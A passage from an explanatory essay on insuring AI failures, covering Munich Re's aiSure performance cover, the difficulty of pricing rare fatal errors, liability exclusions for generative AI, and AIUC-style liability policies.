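Munich Re describes aiSure as suited to "high frequency, low severity events". A failure that happens once in a million replies is too rare to breach an accuracy threshold of 95% or even 99.9%. A policy that pays from the first error can cover it if someone notices the error and can put a price on it. This works for a missed fraud or a bad valuation, where the loss is usually no more than the value of the transaction.

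Insurance against replies that lead to a death is hard to price. Suppose an assistant has given a million replies without such a failure, which puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at three in a million. If each failure would cost $5 million, the expected loss over the next million replies could be anything from almost nothing to $15 million. An insurer that assumed the upper bound would need about $11.6 million in premiums just to pay the expected claims on a policy with a $15 million limit, and hardly anyone would buy the policy at that price.

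Insurers cover rare disasters without first proving how often they happen. They cap each policy, rely on experience with similar risks, and spread the losses over many clients. General liability policies worked this way for AI. Munich Re's 2024 paper *Mind the Gap* judged that existing American policies mostly covered physical damage and injuries caused by AI, with larger gaps for discrimination and purely financial losses. Verisk's broadest exclusion now lets insurers remove cover for injuries and property damage when generative AI is involved. Performance insurance covers some of the financial losses, so a vendor could be well insured for a few hundred bad loan decisions but have no cover for a single fatal dosing error.

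Liability policies such as AIUC's can fill part of that gap. They pay up to a limit after someone has been harmed, but they don't commit the vendor to any failure rate. If many clients use the same dangerously flawed model, spreading the losses among them won't help much.
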